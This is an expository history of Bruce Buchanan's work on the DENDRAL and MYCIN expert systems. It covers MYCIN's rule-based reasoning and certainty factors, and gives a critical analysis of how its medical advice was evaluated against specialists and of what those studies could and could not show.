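# Bruce Buchanan on Artificial Intelligence as an Experimental Science

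## Buchanan, expert systems and the problem of judging a program

Bruce G. Buchanan (born 1940) is a philosopher turned computer scientist who helped build some of the first artificial intelligence programs for solving real problems in chemistry and medicine. He thinks AI is an experimental science, in which researchers learn by building programs, testing them and analysing the results. *Bruce Buchanan's Home Page* referred readers who wanted his view of AI research to his 1988 chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as an Experimental Science". The view grew out of practical work at Stanford University in the 1960s and 1970s, particularly the difficulty he and his colleagues had in finding out whether MYCIN, a medical program, gave good advice.

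### From philosophy to DENDRAL

Buchanan earned a first degree in mathematics from Ohio Wesleyan University in 1961 and a doctorate in philosophy from Michigan State University in 1966, according to the biographical note with his piece in the 25th-anniversary issue of *AI Magazine*. He then went to Stanford, where he did the work that is this history's main subject, and later moved to the University of Pittsburgh, where he held concurrent posts in computer science, philosophy and medicine. He was a founding member of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, its secretary-treasurer from 1986 to 1992 and its president from 1999 to 2001. The University of Pittsburgh's *Bruce G Buchanan* page lists him as an emeritus professor and as co-founder and chief scientific officer of i2k Connect, a Houston company.

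One of his early interests was whether a machine could make scientific discoveries. Many mid-twentieth-century philosophers of science, most famously Karl Popper, held that discovery was a matter for psychology or luck, because logic could help a scientist test a hypothesis but not find one.

DENDRAL, the Stanford project that Buchanan joined, challenged this view. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist, and Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist, had started it in the mid-1960s to study how a program might form hypotheses. Its data came from a mass spectrometer, which bombards a small chemical sample with electrons and records the fragments as a spectrum. Given the spectrum of an unknown compound, DENDRAL proposed molecular structures that would explain it. A companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, used the spectra and known structures of a family of compounds to search for general rules about how those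 molecules break apart, the kind of rules DENDRAL relied on to explain individual compounds.

Buchanan argued in "Mechanizing the Search for Explanatory Hypotheses" (1982) that a working program provides an existence proof that mechanical discovery is possible, and that historical examples cannot do this. A historian may lay out plausible steps by which Kepler reached the ellipse, but the account will rely on Kepler's good judgement at points where nobody has specified what that judgement involved. A program that runs has no such gaps, because a computer carries out only what somebody has written down. However, the proof establishes only that one method is enough to find one kind of hypothesis, in a field whose concepts chemists had already supplied. It does not show whether scientists work that way or whether another method would do better.

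### What makes a program an expert system

Much of DENDRAL's power came from specialised knowledge of chemistry. Its builders kept having to correct and extend that knowledge, which was hard while it was mixed in with the code. They concluded that a program should keep its specialist knowledge in a knowledge base, separate from the code for reasoning with it. An expert system is a program of this kind that uses a large store of specialist knowledge to give advice in a narrow field.

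In *Research on Expert Systems*, Buchanan (1981) gave three marks that distinguish expert systems from other AI programs: utility, performance and transparency. Utility means that the task matters to somebody outside AI. A program that solves the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, may reason very well, but no scientist or engineer needs the answer. Buchanan thought utility the least important of the three, and allowed that including it might be a personal bias more than a part of the definition.

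Buchanan called performance the hallmark of expert systems. The program has to perform as well as good human specialists, and for that it needs the knowledge that separates specialists from novices, most of which is unpublished. Transparency means that a person who knows the field can follow the program's reasoning. The program need not think as a human expert does, but a statistical program that classifies cases accurately and can explain its results only with the algebra of Bayes' theorem does not meet this requirement.

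A program can have some of these marks and lack others. Buchanan noted that high performance is necessary but not sufficient for a useful program, because people won't use a clumsy tool however good its answers are. Testing whether a program's advice is correct is therefore a test of performance, and gives little evidence of whether anyone will use the program or understand it. He also acknowledged that the expert systems of 1981 covered narrow fields and had little information about where their own competence ended, and he recalled Socrates's remark that wisdom includes knowing when not to claim expertise.

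### MYCIN at work

MYCIN, his prototype of an expert system, began as an idea for a program that would check doctors' antibiotic prescriptions and flag the bad ones. In the early 1970s Stanley Cohen, the chief of clinical pharmacology at Stanford's medical school, was working with Buchanan and a medical student, Edward Shortliffe, on a system to warn doctors about drugs that interact badly. After about six months they began discussing the antibiotic program. They soon realised that it would first need expertise in choosing antibiotics, and that doctors could then consult it directly. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a book on the project that Buchanan and Shortliffe edited in 1984, gives this history.

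The need was clear from a 1972 study by Roberts and Visconti, cited in the same chapter. A panel of physicians and pharmacists reviewed the antibiotic treatment of 340 patients in a 500-bed community hospital and judged 13% of the decisions rational and 66% clearly irrational.

The sample consultation in van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* concerns a 55-year-old man with bacteria growing in a blood culture. The laboratory had not yet identified the organism. This is usually the case, since full identification takes a day or two and a very sick patient may not have that long. The doctor at the terminal reported that the organism was rod-shaped and gram-negative, meaning that it does not hold the dye in a standard staining test. The doctor thought it had probably entered through the gut, and rated that answer 6 out of 10. The man had a fever but no burns, and nothing had weakened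 his immune system.

After asking some fifty questions, MYCIN diagnosed bacteremia (bacteria in the bloodstream) and listed four possible identities for the organism, including *E. coli*. It recommended a single drug, gentamicin, at a dose of 119 milligrams intravenously every eight hours for ten days, with a note to change the dose if the kidneys were failing.

To choose a drug, the program searched backward from the goal to the facts, as Shortliffe describes in *Details of the Consultation System*. Every consultation started from one goal rule: if some organism requires treatment, and the program has also considered organisms that the cultures might have missed, then it should list the drugs likely to work and pick the best; otherwise, it should tell the doctor that no treatment is needed.

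To decide whether an organism required treatment, MYCIN looked up the rules that could answer that question. One of them made treatment depend on whether the organism was causing significant disease, so MYCIN looked up the rules for determining that. According to one of these, an organism from a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant. No rule could establish where the sample came from, so the program asked the doctor. This man's sample came from his blood, which is normally sterile, and the program could use that answer to work back through the rules to the question of treatment.

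Computer scientists call this backward chaining. Its advantage is that the program asks a question only when a rule requires the answer. If one condition of a rule fails, the program skips any questions needed only for the rest of that rule. Doctors found it irritating when the obvious questions did not come first, so the programmers made an exception and had MYCIN always ask those at the start.

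A rule is a conditional sentence in the knowledge base stating that certain findings are evidence for a conclusion. MYCIN had about 200 of them in 1975 and nearly 500 by 1978. Rule 36, in plain English, is that if an organism is gram-negative, is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*. MYCIN retrieved this rule, along with all the others that bear on identity, whenever it was trying to identify an organism.

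The rules also made MYCIN transparent. A doctor who wondered why the program had asked a question could type WHY, and the program would display the rule it was trying to apply. Typing WHY again displayed the rule one step higher in the chain. Van Melle points out that this works because each rule is a coherent piece of medical knowledge, which a doctor can read and dispute without seeing the other rules.

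### Putting numbers on evidence

The 0.6 in rule 36 is a certainty factor, a number MYCIN attached to a rule or conclusion to show how strongly the evidence supported it. The scale runs from −1, where the evidence shows the conclusion is false, to +1, where it shows the conclusion is true. Zero means there is either no evidence or equally strong evidence for and against.

DENDRAL had managed without such numbers because its rules were categorical. But Cohen and Stanton Axline, the infectious-disease physician who worked with him on the rules, kept saying that a finding "suggests" a conclusion or "lends credence to" it. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* explains that the team first tried to treat these phrases as probabilities, then gave up a strictly probabilistic reading. Patrick Suppes, a philosopher on Shortliffe's thesis committee, pressed them to say whether they were modelling how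 expert physicians think or how they ought to think. They answered that they were doing neither, and that they wanted a program that made good decisions and that doctors could understand.

MYCIN used certainty factors in two calculations. The first lowered the certainty of a rule's conclusion when the rule's conditions were in doubt. Shortliffe gives the example of a rule, with a factor of 0.8, that a gram-negative rod that needs oxygen belongs to a family of bacteria called Enterobacteriaceae. If the stain was certain (1.0), the rod shape fairly sure (0.8) and the need for oxygen less so (0.6), MYCIN multiplied the lowest of the three, 0.6, by the rule's 0.8 to give the conclusion a certainty factor of 0.48.

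The second sum combines two rules that favour the same conclusion. If the first contributes X and the second Y, and both are positive, the result is

X + Y × (1 − X).

If a second rule supports the same family with a factor of 0.5, the combined factor is 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74. The second rule closes half the gap between 0.48 and certainty (1). The order of the rules doesn't change the result, and the total can't exceed 1 however many such rules are combined.

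Once MYCIN had its list of likely organisms, it could choose a drug. In the early version that Shortliffe describes, the knowledge base recorded how often each drug worked in the laboratory against each organism at Stanford's hospital. For *Pseudomonas* these figures, which were true probabilities, were 0.96 for gentamicin and 0.65 for carbenicillin. When drugs were within 0.05 of each other, MYCIN chose between them using a ranking from the project's specialists. It then checked whether anything about the patient ruled out the top drug, and it gave priority to one drug that covered several organisms over several drugs that covered one each. For the man of 55, gentamicin covered all four possibilities. MYCIN did not require a change if the doctor had already started a drug that might work.

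MYCIN's arithmetic for combining evidence had faults, and the team found some of them by watching the program go wrong. Eight or nine rules in favour of a conclusion could raise its support to 0.999. The original scheme added up the evidence against a conclusion separately and subtracted it, so a single contrary rule at 0.8 brought the total down to 0.199. MYCIN treated any conclusion below 0.2 as unsupported. Around 1977 the team changed the formula for conflicting evidence, and the same case then came out at 0.99.

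*Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* later showed a deeper fault, that the original definition of certainty factors is inconsistent with the functions MYCIN used to combine them. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe recommended belief networks, which look similar but have a firm basis in probability theory, to overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors.

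The team had known about some of these problems early on. In January 1976 Shortliffe set out five alternative schemes in an internal memo. Nobody implemented the one he favoured, partly for lack of time but mainly because MYCIN's decisions already seemed excellent. This is a reasonable defence if the aim is a program that works, but it depends heavily on what "excellent" meant and how anyone knew the decisions were that good.

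### A hundred cases and some impressed doctors

The team faced that difficulty almost from the start. Shortliffe kept a prototype running from the first months, so at each meeting Cohen and Axline could see the effect of the rules they had proposed at the last one. They criticised the results, and the team changed the rules and ran more cases. By 1973, according to *The Problem of Evaluation*, a later chapter of the 1984 book, the team had run perhaps a hundred cases of bacteremia through MYCIN, revising the knowledge base whenever they found a problem. Cohen and Axline were increasingly impressed by its advice.

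This is a very good way to improve a program but a poor way to judge one. The team had used the hundred cases to repair the rules, and a program's success on cases it has been adjusted to handle shows little about how it will do with the next patient. The doctors who admired MYCIN's advice had also supplied the knowledge in its rules, so they were to some extent approving of their own advice.

Everyone on the project seems to have agreed that it would be inadequate to assess or report the work on "anecdotal accolades alone". Critics had already faulted many projects in AI and medical computing for doing so. Cohen and Axline, who had supplied most of the accolades, encouraged the team to try MYCIN on randomly selected patients, and Shortliffe began designing the experiment.

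## Three evaluations of MYCIN, 1974 to 1979

Shortliffe reported the experiment in his 1974 dissertation. He asked five specialists, all faculty members or fellows in Stanford's Division of Infectious Diseases, to criticise MYCIN's advice on 15 patients with bacteremia. The project called specialists who judged the program's advice evaluators. Each evaluator ran the first case through the program to get a feeling for how it worked, then read printouts of MYCIN's questions and advice for the other 14.

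Shortliffe inserted his own questions at several points in each printout, so the evaluators judged the steps as well as the final advice. They assessed whether MYCIN had correctly concluded that the patient needed treatment, whether it had picked out the organisms that mattered and identified them correctly, and whether the drugs it recommended would cover the likely ones.

The approval rating was just under 75%. This encouraged the team but seemed too low for an expert program, and nobody knew what rating a human specialist would have received. Running the study also exposed other faults, which *The Problem of Evaluation* describes. The evaluators complained that they could not get a feel for a patient from a list of questions, and wondered how the program could. They knew the advice came from a computer, and there was evidence that they held it to different and perhaps stricter standards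 than they would have applied to a human consultant. They also worked in the same place as the program's builders. Prescribing habits and bacterial resistance to particular drugs vary between regions, so some critics wanted to know how MYCIN would do outside Stanford.

The second study, in the mid-1970s, dealt with some of these problems. It again used 15 cases of bacteremia, but only five of its ten evaluators came from Stanford. They worked mainly from copies of the patients' charts instead of printouts, and the copies stopped at the point where a doctor had to choose treatment. The team also paid a small honorarium, because several of the first evaluators had balked at the time the work took. The money did not help much, and some evaluators kept the booklets for more than a year.

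These evaluators still knew they were judging a computer. One commented that MYCIN lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is", and that a doctor would have to see such a patient to judge. This may be true, but the evaluator had also judged the case without seeing the patient.

Approval was again about 75%. This discouraged the team, who had considerably refined the knowledge base since the first study. Perhaps the new rules had not improved the advice, or perhaps specialists disagreed with each other so much that nobody could score far above 75%. The team could not tell which, because the study had no human prescriptions to compare with MYCIN's.

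Readers may also see a figure of 90.9% for the second study, which is compatible with the 75% only if the two figures count different things. *The Problem of Evaluation* describes the 75% in two ways, as overall approval and as the share of cases in which a majority of the experts approved. A likely explanation for the difference between the 75% and the 90.9% is that the higher figure covers only the Stanford evaluators, who would have shared many of the prescribing habits in MYCIN's rules. If so, it measures agreement with local practice, and the 75% better reflects what specialists in general thought.

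### Why expert opinion was the gold standard

All three studies relied mainly on specialists' opinions. Such studies need a gold standard, an answer that researchers accept as correct and compare with the program's answer. In medicine this is often the result of a procedure that doctors would like to avoid. For example, researchers can assess a new blood test for liver disease by comparing its results with biopsies from the same patients.

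The team counted MYCIN as correct if it agreed with the experts, even if both turned out to be mistaken. They did not judge it by whether the patient recovered, because patients with serious infections sometimes die despite the best available treatment and sometimes improve on the wrong drug. They also did not judge it by the organism that the laboratory eventually identified. If MYCIN recommended drugs for four plausible bacteria and the culture grew a fifth, so rare that no specialist on the case had expected it, the team did not think it made sense to call the program wrong.

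Having specialists judge the program's recommendations is a sensible way to evaluate a decision that a doctor has to make before the laboratory results arrive, but it cannot detect a mistake that all the specialists share. It also cannot show that a program is better than its judges, because any recommendation they dislike counts against it, whatever would have happened to the patient.

### The meningitis study

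By the third study, the team had extended MYCIN to meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, including Buchanan and Cohen, 1979) describes a design that fixed the two main faults that remained. The evaluators did not know that a computer was involved, and they judged MYCIN's advice alongside that of human doctors.

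A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its rules for meningitis chose ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital affiliated with Stanford. The cases had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, with no more than three viral cases. For each patient, the team summarized in detail the history, examination, laboratory results and time in hospital up to the point of treatment. They ran MYCIN on the summaries alone and did not modify the program, so this was a fairer test than one using the hundred cases from which they had repaired its rules.

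Eight people at Stanford who had no connection with the project prescribed treatment from the same summaries. They were five faculty specialists in infectious disease, a senior fellow in the same field, a senior resident (a doctor still in specialist training) and a senior medical student. They could consult any textbook and had no time limit. The evaluation also included MYCIN and the treatment that the county hospital's doctors had actually given, for a total of ten prescribers.

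The eight evaluators were specialists from outside Stanford who had published clinical reports on managing meningitis. The team gave them each patient's summary with its ten prescriptions, in random order and in a standard format, to keep the evaluators from knowing who or what had written each one. This is called blinding. For each patient, the evaluators first wrote down their own treatment, then rated each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. Eight evaluators rating ten prescriptions for each of ten patients produced 800 ratings.

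In the results below, a prescription counts as acceptable if the evaluator put it in either of the first two categories. A majority means at least five of the eight evaluators.

| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable, out of 80 | Cases with majority approval, out of 10 | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Best faculty member | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
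| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| County hospital's doctors | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Mean of five faculty members | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN's score was lower than the 75% of the earlier studies, but it was much better evidence that the program was good, because it could now be compared with the scores of faculty members. The team had previously thought that MYCIN should win majority approval in at least 90% of cases before it was used in a clinic. No faculty member scored above 50% by that measure. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports that faculty members received "at best a 70-80% rating", but this does not match the published results. By either account, the 90% target required more agreement than existed among specialists.

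The last column applies a second criterion, which does use the identity of the organism. Five prescribers, including MYCIN, never missed a treatable organism. Most of the seven failures involved tuberculous meningitis, for which prescribers ordered ordinary antibiotics or nothing. Yu and colleagues did not rely on this criterion alone because a doctor can satisfy it by prescribing too much. The county hospital's doctors, for example, covered every organism, but in eight cases they used two or three drugs, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

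MYCIN was more selective, and this sometimes counted against it. In all three cases where it failed to win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone. One of these patients had meningococcal meningitis, and four evaluators had also prescribed only penicillin. The other four wanted to add chloramphenicol until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they rated MYCIN's treatment unacceptable. In the other two cases, most evaluators preferred a combination of drugs. Penicillin covered the organism in all three patients, so the ratings partly reflect how cautious a specialist likes to be before laboratory results arrive.

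### How much the lead is worth

Yu and colleagues conclude that MYCIN "compares favorably" with Stanford's infectious disease specialists. That describes the scores fairly, and the specialists were a demanding comparison, since three of the five faculty members would have qualified as evaluators themselves. But the results are too close to say that MYCIN beat them. It led the best faculty member by 2 ratings in 80, so one evaluator changing their mind about two cases could have produced a tie. On majority approval, it tied with the doctors who had treated the patients.

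The paper's main statistical result is an F test, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. The result was F = 3.29 with 9 and 70 degrees of freedom, and p < 0.01. If all ten prescribers had been equally acceptable to evaluators like these, differences this large would have turned up less than one time in a hundred. But the test shows only that the prescribers were not all equally acceptable, which could be true just because the student was much worse than everyone else.

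The evaluation also included Tukey's range test, which looks for differences between particular pairs of prescribers, but the paper gives no figures for individual pairs. A rough calculation from the published totals and the value of F suggests that two prescribers had to be about 22 ratings apart for the difference to be statistically significant. MYCIN was 28 ahead of the student but only 18 ahead of the lowest-rated faculty member. The study therefore gives good evidence that MYCIN prescribed better than the student, but does not establish that it was better than any of the specialists.

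The degrees of freedom, 9 and 70, show another limit of the test. The first is the number of prescribers minus one. The second is the number of scores minus the number of prescribers, so there were 80 scores, or eight per prescriber. Since there were eight evaluators, each score must have been one evaluator's total for one prescriber across all ten patients. A test on these totals cannot account for variation from case to case. It gives some idea of whether other evaluators would have rated the prescribers differently on these ten patients, but not of whether the ranking would have been the same with ten other patients.

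Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the study's main limitation was its small number of cases. They argue that each evaluator already had to analyse ten complex cases and rate 100 prescriptions, and that busy specialists would not do much more. The shorter forms did come back in less than half the time the second study had taken. They defend choosing hard cases because consecutive or random admissions might have covered too narrow a range of disease to test either MYCIN or the doctors fully. They add that their trials of the program on several hundred other meningitis cases confirmed its competence.

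The argument about range is good. If most admissions had been straightforward, nearly everybody might have prescribed the same drug, and the study would have revealed little about expertise. But a deliberately difficult set cannot show how often MYCIN would give acceptable advice in ordinary practice, and ten patients are few even for comparing specialists on difficult cases. The several hundred other cases don't make up for this, because the authors do not report blinded ratings for them.

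In six of the ten hard cases, no organisms were visible in the fluid from around the patient's brain and spine, so the prescribers had to choose drugs on clinical grounds. The authors expected that the evaluators would have agreed more on routine cases, and disagreement among the evaluators turned out to be a large part of what the study measured.

### How far the evaluators agreed

In 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, reexamined the 800 ratings to see how reliable they were. *The Problem of Evaluation* draws on his internal memo.

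He began with contradictions in the evaluators' ratings. In 15 instances an evaluator had rejected a prescription identical to their own, and in 22 others an evaluator had given different ratings to identical treatments for the same patient. Together these made up 4.6% of the data. Some probably arose because the forms listed doses as well as drugs. Evaluators were instructed to judge only the choice of drugs, but some seem to have marked treatments down for doses they disliked.

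Disagreement between evaluators was a bigger problem. Letsinger called a prescription generally acceptable if at least six of the eight evaluators accepted it, and generally unacceptable if no more than two did. Of the 100 prescriptions, 53 fell in between. He also calculated how often each pair of evaluators gave the same verdict. The average was 0.591, so two specialists would disagree about whether a treatment was acceptable roughly four times in ten.

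Even 0.591 makes agreement look better than it was, because two people who judge independently will often agree by luck. Letsinger gives the prescribers' mean score as 0.585. Suppose that two evaluators each accept 58.5% of prescriptions, with no connection between their choices. They will both accept a given prescription with probability 0.585² = 0.342, and both reject it with probability 0.415² = 0.172, so they will agree about 0.51 of the time. The usual correction for chance divides the agreement above this level by the most there could have been:

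(0.591 − 0.514) / (1 − 0.514) ≈ 0.16.

On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The calculation is rough and is not Letsinger's. The published ratings average 53.5%, not 58.5%, which gives 0.18, but agreement was poor with either figure.

Letsinger looked for a pattern that might explain the evaluators' disagreement, but found none that explained much. The disagreement was spread fairly evenly across cases and prescribers, so he could not attribute it to a few odd ones. Differences in strictness did not explain it either, because pairs of evaluators who accepted similar proportions of prescriptions were no more likely to agree (the rank correlation was 0.035). There were faint signs of different schools of thought. Evaluators 1, 3 and 4 tended to side with each other, as did 2 and 6, but evaluator 8 agreed more than usual with all five.

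He also considered whether the method exaggerated the disagreement. If four prescribers recommend the same treatment and two evaluators differ about it, the pair count includes four disagreements instead of one. When he merged equivalent prescriptions, the ten prescribers together averaged only 4.2 different recommendations per patient.

Merging them let Letsinger score the evaluators as well as the prescribers. In 71 of 80 instances, an evaluator's own treatment matched one that a prescriber had given, so Letsinger could treat it as another prescription and see how the other evaluators had judged it. The evaluators' mean score by this method was 0.699, and half of them scored above the best prescriber. If the best prescriber was still MYCIN, as in the published ratings, the program would have come fifth out of 18, which is still an excellent result.

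The evaluators may have had an unfair advantage over the Stanford doctors, who had no list of prescriptions to consult. The evaluators were supposed to write down their own treatment before turning the page to see the ten prescriptions, but nobody could make them do so, and the list may have reminded some of them of a drug they had overlooked. Blinding hid who had written each prescription but did not remove this possible advantage.

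Letsinger also explained that if evaluators agree only half the time, every prescriber tends towards 40 ratings out of 80, and real differences in skill disappear. The finding that MYCIN was about as good as the specialists is therefore weaker than it looks. The evaluation still placed the student clearly below MYCIN, but it would probably have missed a moderate difference between MYCIN and a good specialist, in either direction.

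### Judging the reasoning as well as the answer

The MYCIN studies made evaluation more rigorous by narrowing what evaluators judged. Evaluators in the first study judged several steps leading to a recommendation, while those in the third saw only each prescriber's final recommendation. This made blinding practical and saved time, but evaluators could no longer tell whether the program had reached a good prescription for good reasons.

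Chandrasekaran (1983), in *On Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Systems for Medical Diagnosis*, argued that an evaluation should look at a system's intermediate conclusions as well as its final answer. He proposed measuring both the accuracy of the diagnosis and the structure of the reasoning. He wanted to use the structure to estimate how well a system would scale up to a larger field of medicine, since a program might diagnose a small set of diseases accurately by a method that would become unmanageable with many more.

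Buchanan's group had an answer to part of this. As they had told Suppes, they were not modelling how doctors think, and many designers did not mind how a program reached its advice so long as the advice was appropriate. That seems right for deciding whether MYCIN's prescriptions for meningitis were acceptable. But the group also recognised a growing view that expert-level performance might require closer attention to how experts solve problems. Chandrasekaran's point about scale is harder to answer from the third study, because it covered one kind of infection and the evaluators were not asked to assess the rules.

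Chandrasekaran also warned against the "superhuman human" fallacy, the mistake of measuring a program against an ideal expert whom no real person could match, and the MYCIN team agreed with him. The team's original target of 90% approval had come close to making this mistake, which they discovered only when they gave human prescribers the same test.

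## From one program to a method for the field, 1984 to 1994

By the end of the 1970s the team had reasonable evidence that MYCIN prescribed antibiotics about as well as Stanford's specialists. Other researchers could learn little from this finding about how to build a different program. In *Rule-Based Expert Systems*, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) reviewed MYCIN and the ten years of work that grew out of it, looking for lessons about AI in general.

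The *Preface* calls AI "largely an experimental science" because researchers have made at least as much progress by building and analysing programs as by examining theoretical questions. It counts the 1974 version of MYCIN as an experiment. MYCIN tested a hypothesis from earlier work at Stanford, that rules are sufficient for the high performance, flexibility and understandability the team wanted from an expert consultant. DENDRAL had not settled this, since its rules held much of its knowledge of mass spectrometry but ordinary program code held considerably more. The team wanted to see whether using only rules would work in medicine.

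Buchanan and Shortliffe report a positive answer and rank it among the best-known lessons in the history of AI. That answer needs some qualification, because rules worked much better for diagnosis than for choosing drugs. Choosing a set of drugs to cover all the likely organisms was hard to express in rules, so MYCIN had a few rules that called specialised procedures for that step.

### What success and failure can show

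The book's last chapter, *Major Lessons from This Work*, explains the logic of the experiment. MYCIN's designers had chosen a model of diagnosis, a way of representing knowledge, a strategy for deciding which rules to try, a way of handling uncertainty, and a method for building the knowledge base. Their working hypothesis was that these five choices were sufficient to build a program that performed demonstrably well. Buchanan and Shortliffe call this sufficiency claim weak because it leaves open whether the design is necessary or could be improved.

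MYCIN's results show that backward chaining is good enough for expert performance, but they give no reason to think that expert performance requires it. MYCIN could instead have gone down its list of 120 organisms one at a time, asking what evidence there was for and against each. The consultation would have been unpleasant for the doctor, but the diagnoses would have been the same.

If MYCIN had prescribed badly, the team would have had reason to think at least one of the five choices was wrong, but they would not have known which. Its success doesn't show that all five were right, because a good choice may have made up for a poor one. It is also hard to decide when a program of this kind has failed, because the usual response to a bad result was to add or repair rules and try again, and a determined team can do that for years. Buchanan and Shortliffe admit that they were always tempted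 to add rules before reconsidering the whole framework, and that this would make them slow to discover its fundamental limitations.

The team did accept failure in one case. They had assumed that a knowledge base good enough for solving problems would also be good enough for teaching, so they built GUIDON, which used MYCIN's rules to tutor students. The assumption was false because a rule saying that A is evidence for B may skip steps between A and B, including one that can't be observed. A practising doctor can do without these steps, but a student who never sees them has to memorise a scattered collection of rules. The failure was useful because it showed what the rules had left out, and it prompted William Clancey to reorganise MYCIN's knowledge in a new program called NEOMYCIN.

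The team also tried keeping MYCIN's reasoning code and replacing its knowledge. They called the program without its medical knowledge EMYCIN, for "essential MYCIN", and used it to build systems for interpreting lung tests, diagnosing blood-clotting disorders and advising engineers, among other things. These working systems were better evidence that the reasoning code was general than any argument about its design. They also showed that some of MYCIN's features were dispensable, since SACON, the engineering system, performed well with every certainty factor set to 1.

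Knowing where a design stops working helps the next builder more than knowing that it worked once. EMYCIN suited problems that involved classifying a fixed set of data using a list of possible answers. It did not suit problems that required tight control over the order of steps, and the team stopped using it for two medical programs of that kind.

### Hypotheses found afterwards

This account makes the work sound more orderly than it was. Buchanan and Shortliffe acknowledge that they were not always aware of the hypotheses they were testing, that they could state many of the results only in retrospect, and that the experiments were "not nearly as carefully planned" as clinical trials. They argue that explorers of unknown territory can still learn by looking back over the path they took.

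That is fair, but the way the editors put the book together calls for some caution. They chose studies that, at least in retrospect, posed clear questions and produced clear results, then restated the questions, reinterpreted the results and cut what they considered red herrings. A result is stronger evidence for a hypothesis written down beforehand than for one found later, because researchers with enough freedom can usually find a hypothesis that fits. Readers cannot tell how many less tidy studies the editors passed over.

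The last chapter shows the risk when it describes the cases in the meningitis study as "randomly selected, hard cases", although a physician had picked them. But the editors also include several results that went against their expectations, and the team had designed the meningitis study in advance to test MYCIN's performance.

### Nine steps from design to release

For later projects, *The Problem of Evaluation* recommends a more deliberate approach with nine steps, from the first design to general release. The steps draw on a 1975 discussion by Shortliffe and Randall Davis, so the team had some of this plan in mind before the meningitis study. Each step has its own question, paraphrased here.

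| Step | What the builders do | What they need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Design the system and set long-range goals | What would count as success, and how could they measure it? |
| 2 | Build a prototype | Can the design handle a few cases? |
| 3 | Refine it on informal test cases | How did it do on this case? |
| 4 | Formally evaluate its performance | Does it give expert-level advice on randomly selected cases? |
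| 5 | Formally evaluate its acceptability | Will the intended users accept it? |
| 6 | Run it for a long period in one setting | What problems appear with many cases and users? |
| 7 | Study its effects in a larger community | Does it improve the work, at a reasonable cost? |
| 8 | Adapt it for wide distribution | Can it run on smaller or more portable machines? |
| 9 | Release and maintain it | Does it succeed in general use, and is its knowledge current? |

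Following this order lets designers take the results of earlier studies for granted in each new one. If a program gave expert-level advice at step 4 but doctors reject it at step 5, its designers can assume the problem is something like the wording of its questions or an awkward keyboard.

This reasoning can be no stronger than the evidence from step 4. The meningitis study used ten hand-picked cases, so if doctors elsewhere had rejected MYCIN, the reason might still have been bad advice on their own patients. MYCIN's advice also depended on what the user typed, and in the study the project team ran the program themselves from carefully prepared summaries. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, once told MYCIN that a culture had come from the amniotic fluid of a male patient, and the program accepted this. McCarthy did it maliciously, but a tired doctor can also mistype an answer, and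 a test in which experts enter the data would not show how often such mistakes lead to bad advice.

If the result at step 4 is poor, the builders return to step 3 to correct the knowledge base. A new rule may interact with old ones and worsen the program's advice on cases it used to handle well. To guard against this, the chapter recommends keeping a library of old cases on the computer and running all of them through the program after changes. Programmers now call this regression testing. It can show that a repair has not worsened the program's advice on the library cases, but it has the same weakness as the hundred cases on which the team first refined MYCIN, because the builders have already seen the answers.

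Many systems never got beyond step 3. MYCIN and SRI International's PROSPECTOR reached step 4. According to the chapter, essentially no expert system had gone through a formal evaluation at step 5.

### How much the numbers mattered

The nine steps test a program as a whole. Researchers can find out how much one feature contributes with a sensitivity analysis, in which they change the feature gradually and see how much the program's output changes. In 1979 Clancey, then a student on the project, and Greg Cooper did this with MYCIN's certainty factors.

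The team had been arguing about certainty factors for years. In February 1976 Victor Yu was writing the meningitis rules and assigning the factors in steps of 0.05. Many were no higher than 0.2, MYCIN's threshold for accepting a conclusion, because Yu wanted small pieces of clinical evidence to add up. Clancey objected in an email to the group that nobody had a sure intuition about how 0.05 differed from 0.1. He had already found that changing factors by as much as 0.2 did not affect MYCIN's performance, so long as they stayed above the threshold. Yu replied that this was certainly not true of the meningitis rules. *Major Lessons from This Work* treats the dispute as one between two styles of writing rules, but it was also a factual disagreement that the team could settle by experiment.

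Clancey and Cooper ran the ten cases from the meningitis study through MYCIN with every certainty factor in the rules rounded to a coarser scale. MYCIN normally divided the range from 0 to 1 into 1,000 intervals, and they tried ten, five, four, three and two. On the four-interval scale, for example, rule 36's factor of 0.6 would become 0.5. MYCIN combined the rounded numbers in the usual way, and Clancey and Cooper compared its list of likely organisms and the treatment it recommended with the originals. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives the results.

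| Intervals between 0 and 1 | Cases with different organisms, out of 10 | Cases with different treatment, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

The cases in the last column are also in the column before it, because the treatment changed only when the list of organisms did. Rounding to ten intervals removes differences of 0.05, yet it changed the organisms in only one case and the treatment in none. This result favours Clancey's side of the argument.

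The two-interval scale allowed only the values 0, 0.5 and 1. Apart from rules that reached their conclusions with certainty, the most common factors in MYCIN were around 0.8 and 0.2. These became 1 and 0, so strong evidence counted as proof and a lot of weak evidence was ignored. MYCIN still recommended the same treatment in seven of the ten cases.

One reason for this is that MYCIN's chains of reasoning were short, and often only one rule bore on a conclusion, so errors had little chance to build up. Another is that a single drug covers many organisms, so the list of organisms can change without affecting the prescription. The team concluded that the content of the rules mattered more than the exact numbers attached to them.

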